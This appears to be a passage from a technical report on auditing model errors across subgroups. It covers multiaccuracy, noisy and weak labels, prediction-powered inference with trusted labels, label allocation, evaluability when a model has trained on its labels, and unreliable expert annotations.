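The researchers tested the method on a classifier that identified gender from faces. The auditor received no labels for race and did not treat gender as a group attribute. In one test, with 855 audit images, the error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%. The test set had only about 89 dark-skinned women, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The images the auditor scored as most biased were all of women in the first round and of dark-skinned women in the second, so a developer could have used them to recognize the problem.

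In another test, on a dataset with fewer women, one group got worse.

| | Share of faces | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 23.1% | 11.3% |
| Men | 79% | 0.7% | 3.2% |

For every thousand faces, the corrected classifier made about 25 fewer mistakes on women and 20 more on men. Kim and colleagues report that overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but the errors in the table imply 4.9% after the correction. Either way, the average improved while the results for men got worse. This shows that repairing one subgroup can degrade another, but it is not evidence about weak supervision, because the labels were correct and the baseline was the classifier before correction.

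The algorithm has a "do no harm" guarantee, but a loose one:

group's new error ≤ 3 × its old error + 4β

where β is a tolerance that the developer can reduce by choosing a smaller α. A group that starts with 10% error could end with just over 30%. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and expected no increase in practice, although the men's error rate more than quadrupled.

Multiaccuracy concerns one model's errors, but a developer could train the same kind of auditor to predict where a student is worse than its supervisor. The auditor would learn from the scores of +1, −1 and 0 suggested earlier for slice discovery. On a yes-or-no task, the zeros need no expert labels because they occur exactly when the student and supervisor agree. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) also keeps the sign of a difference, to identify which group a model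 favours.

### What noisy labels do to the guarantees

If the auditor uses weak labels, its guarantee applies only to those labels. For any group,

bias against the truth = bias against the weak labels + bias of the weak labels

The algorithm reduces the first term on the right and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose 40% of the requests in a slice are harmful, the supervisor marks 10% as harmful, and the student has learned to mark 40%. The auditor would report that the student's rate was 30 points too high, and the algorithm would push it down towards 10%.

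Multiaccuracy can still protect a slice whose own labels are good. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, show that ordinary training lacks this protection. In their example, a model must answer all 0 or all 1, and half the correct labels are 0. A few wrong labels can change which answer is more common, and so reverse the model's answers on a huge number of cases whose labels were correct. For suitable multiaccurate algorithms, Hu and colleagues prove that

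group's share × change in its average prediction ≤ change in the labels and cases inside the group + a small error

so mistakes elsewhere have little effect on the group. In tests on census data, their correction protected groups from deliberately altered labels without reducing accuracy.

The protection depends on good labels in the slice, and it can remove the benefit of weak-to-strong training. In the earlier example, where the student could learn only a constant, requiring multiaccuracy on both groups would prevent the loss on the slice, but only by making the student copy all the supervisor's answers.

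Correcting for the noise is possible when its source is well understood. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, consider a developer who has a sample of positive cases and a larger set with no labels. If the developer also knows what share of all cases are positive, then

group's bias = share positive × share of positives in the group − average of (membership × prediction)

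Suppose 10% of all requests are harmful and a fifth of the harmful ones belong to one slice. Harmful requests in the slice then make up 2% of the data. If the slice is 5% of the data, its true rate of harm is 40%. If the model's average prediction in the slice is 25%, that prediction is 15 points too low. The developer can calculate this error without any labels for harmless requests.

The correction works only if the positive sample represents all the positives. If nobody recognized the harmful requests written in code, the sample would contain too few of them and the model's low predictions would look correct. A weak supervisor's errors often vary between slices in this way, and measuring how they vary requires trusted labels.

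### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of cheap labels with a small number of trusted ones. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, write the estimate as

estimate = trusted average + ω × (cheap average on all cases − cheap average on the trusted cases)

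Suppose a language model judges a student's answers to 10,000 cases in a slice and marks 12% as wrong. Experts check 100 of the cases and find 17 errors. The judge marked 13 of the same 100 as wrong, because it missed five errors and marked one correct answer as wrong. With ω set to 1, the estimated error rate is 17 + (12 − 13) = 16%, and the margin is 4.8 points. The expert labels alone would give a margin of 7.4 points, and reducing it to 4.8 would take nearly 240 labels.

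The method allows for a biased judge because the experts measure the bias. If the judge tends to mark the student's mistakes as correct, as judges from the same model family often do, the correction accounts for the mistakes it missed. A very inaccurate judge could make the estimate noisier than one from the trusted labels alone, so Zou and colleagues choose ω from the data. Given enough data, this makes the estimate at least as precise as using only the trusted labels. They extend the method to false positive rates, true positive rates and ROC AUC, and to cases where the unlabelled data come from a different population. The training method by Shoham and colleagues uses the same kind of correction.

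Other shortcuts are riskier. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that an earlier method for auditing small groups can give precise but wrong results when its statistical assumptions fail.

An average over all the data may say little about a particular kind of case. Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, estimate the result at a single point, such as for people of a certain age and education. They give more weight to similar cases, which leaves few effective labels. The variance of their estimate has two main parts:

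variance of weighted corrections ÷ number of trusted labels + variance of weighted predictions ÷ number of unlabelled cases

When unlabelled cases are plentiful, the second part is close to zero, so the precision depends on how far the predictions are from the truth near that point. The method gave much narrower intervals than trusted labels alone on census incomes and blog post popularity. It assumes that the quantity varies smoothly between similar cases, so it could miss a subgroup with a sharp boundary, such as requests that contain a specific code word.

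*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents a method for choosing which cases in each group experts should label. It gives every case a chance of selection that depends on the model's uncertainty and on how much the case's group contributes to the variance of the final estimate. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides each correction by that chance, so a correction to a case with a 20% chance counts five times. Ma and Candès used it on chest X-rays to compare how common enlarged hearts were in patients over and under 40. The estimates were about as precise as those from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels.

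Confident mistakes remain a problem because experts will seldom see them. Suppose a case in a slice of 1,000 has a 2% chance of selection. If experts check it and find a mistake, the correction counts 50 times and changes the slice's estimated error by five percentage points. Ma and Candès reduce such jumps by making the chance of selection a smooth function of uncertainty. A random sample may still be better for a slice where the developer suspects confident errors.

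### Labels the student has already seen

These calculations assume that the developer didn't train the student on the trusted labels. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) shows that with fresh labels, the number needed for an error margin of α grows with 1/α², however complicated the model is. If the student may have trained on the labelled cases, an evaluator needs enough labels to determine the correct rule for the whole task. In general, that number is at least about the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, which is the largest number of cases that those rules could label in every possible combination. Extra unlabelled data can't reduce this minimum.

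The proof starts with two rules that agree on every labelled case but differ elsewhere. The student has learned one of them, so it makes no mistakes if that rule is correct and some if the other is. The labels and the student's answers are the same either way, so no evaluator can tell which rule is correct.

Suppose a task's answer depends on whether an odd number of features in some unknown subset are present. With 1,000 features, an evaluator would need on the order of 1,000 labels if the student had trained on them, while about 100 labels kept out of training would give a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Nobody knows the VC dimension of a task such as recognizing harmful requests, so a developer can't use the bound to calculate how many labels to buy. The bound also assumes the labels are correct. It is still a reason to keep some labels out of training. A developer who used 100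 labels to fix a subgroup failure would need a new set to check the fix.

Talwar also proves that labels the model has seen can still be enough when a small number of inputs account for nearly all the data. In a large collection of Reddit posts, for instance, 10,000 distinct words accounted for nearly 93% of all word occurrences. But a rare subgroup is likely to be in the remaining data.

### Slices where experts are unreliable

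Expert labels may also be wrong, and random mistakes make a real difference look smaller. If experts were right about only 75% of the disagreements, the reliability estimated earlier for judgements of harmlessness, the four-point loss would look like two points. A developer who knew the 75% figure could correct the result by doubling it. But the margin would then grow to 3.8 points, and bringing it back to 1.8 would take more than four times as many labels.

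Asking more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested whether disagreement between people's annotations and a model's predictions can reveal groups with bad labels. The method could identify the affected group when the errors stood out from the rest of the data, but it was less sensitive when the model had learned the errors or when the groups already differed in difficulty or annotation style. The paper presents the results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of the true error rate.

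For some slices, a better source of truth becomes available later, such as a test that a program fails or a CT scan showing a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed on the X-ray. Without such a source, a developer can still calculate a range for the difference in accuracy between the student and the supervisor. Suppose experts can confidently settle only 60 of the 100 disagreements, and the student is right in 15 of those 60. Depending on the other 40, the student is right in 15 to 55 of the 100. Its accuracy on the slice could therefore be anywhere from seven points lower than the supervisor's to one point higher, before allowing for sampling error.
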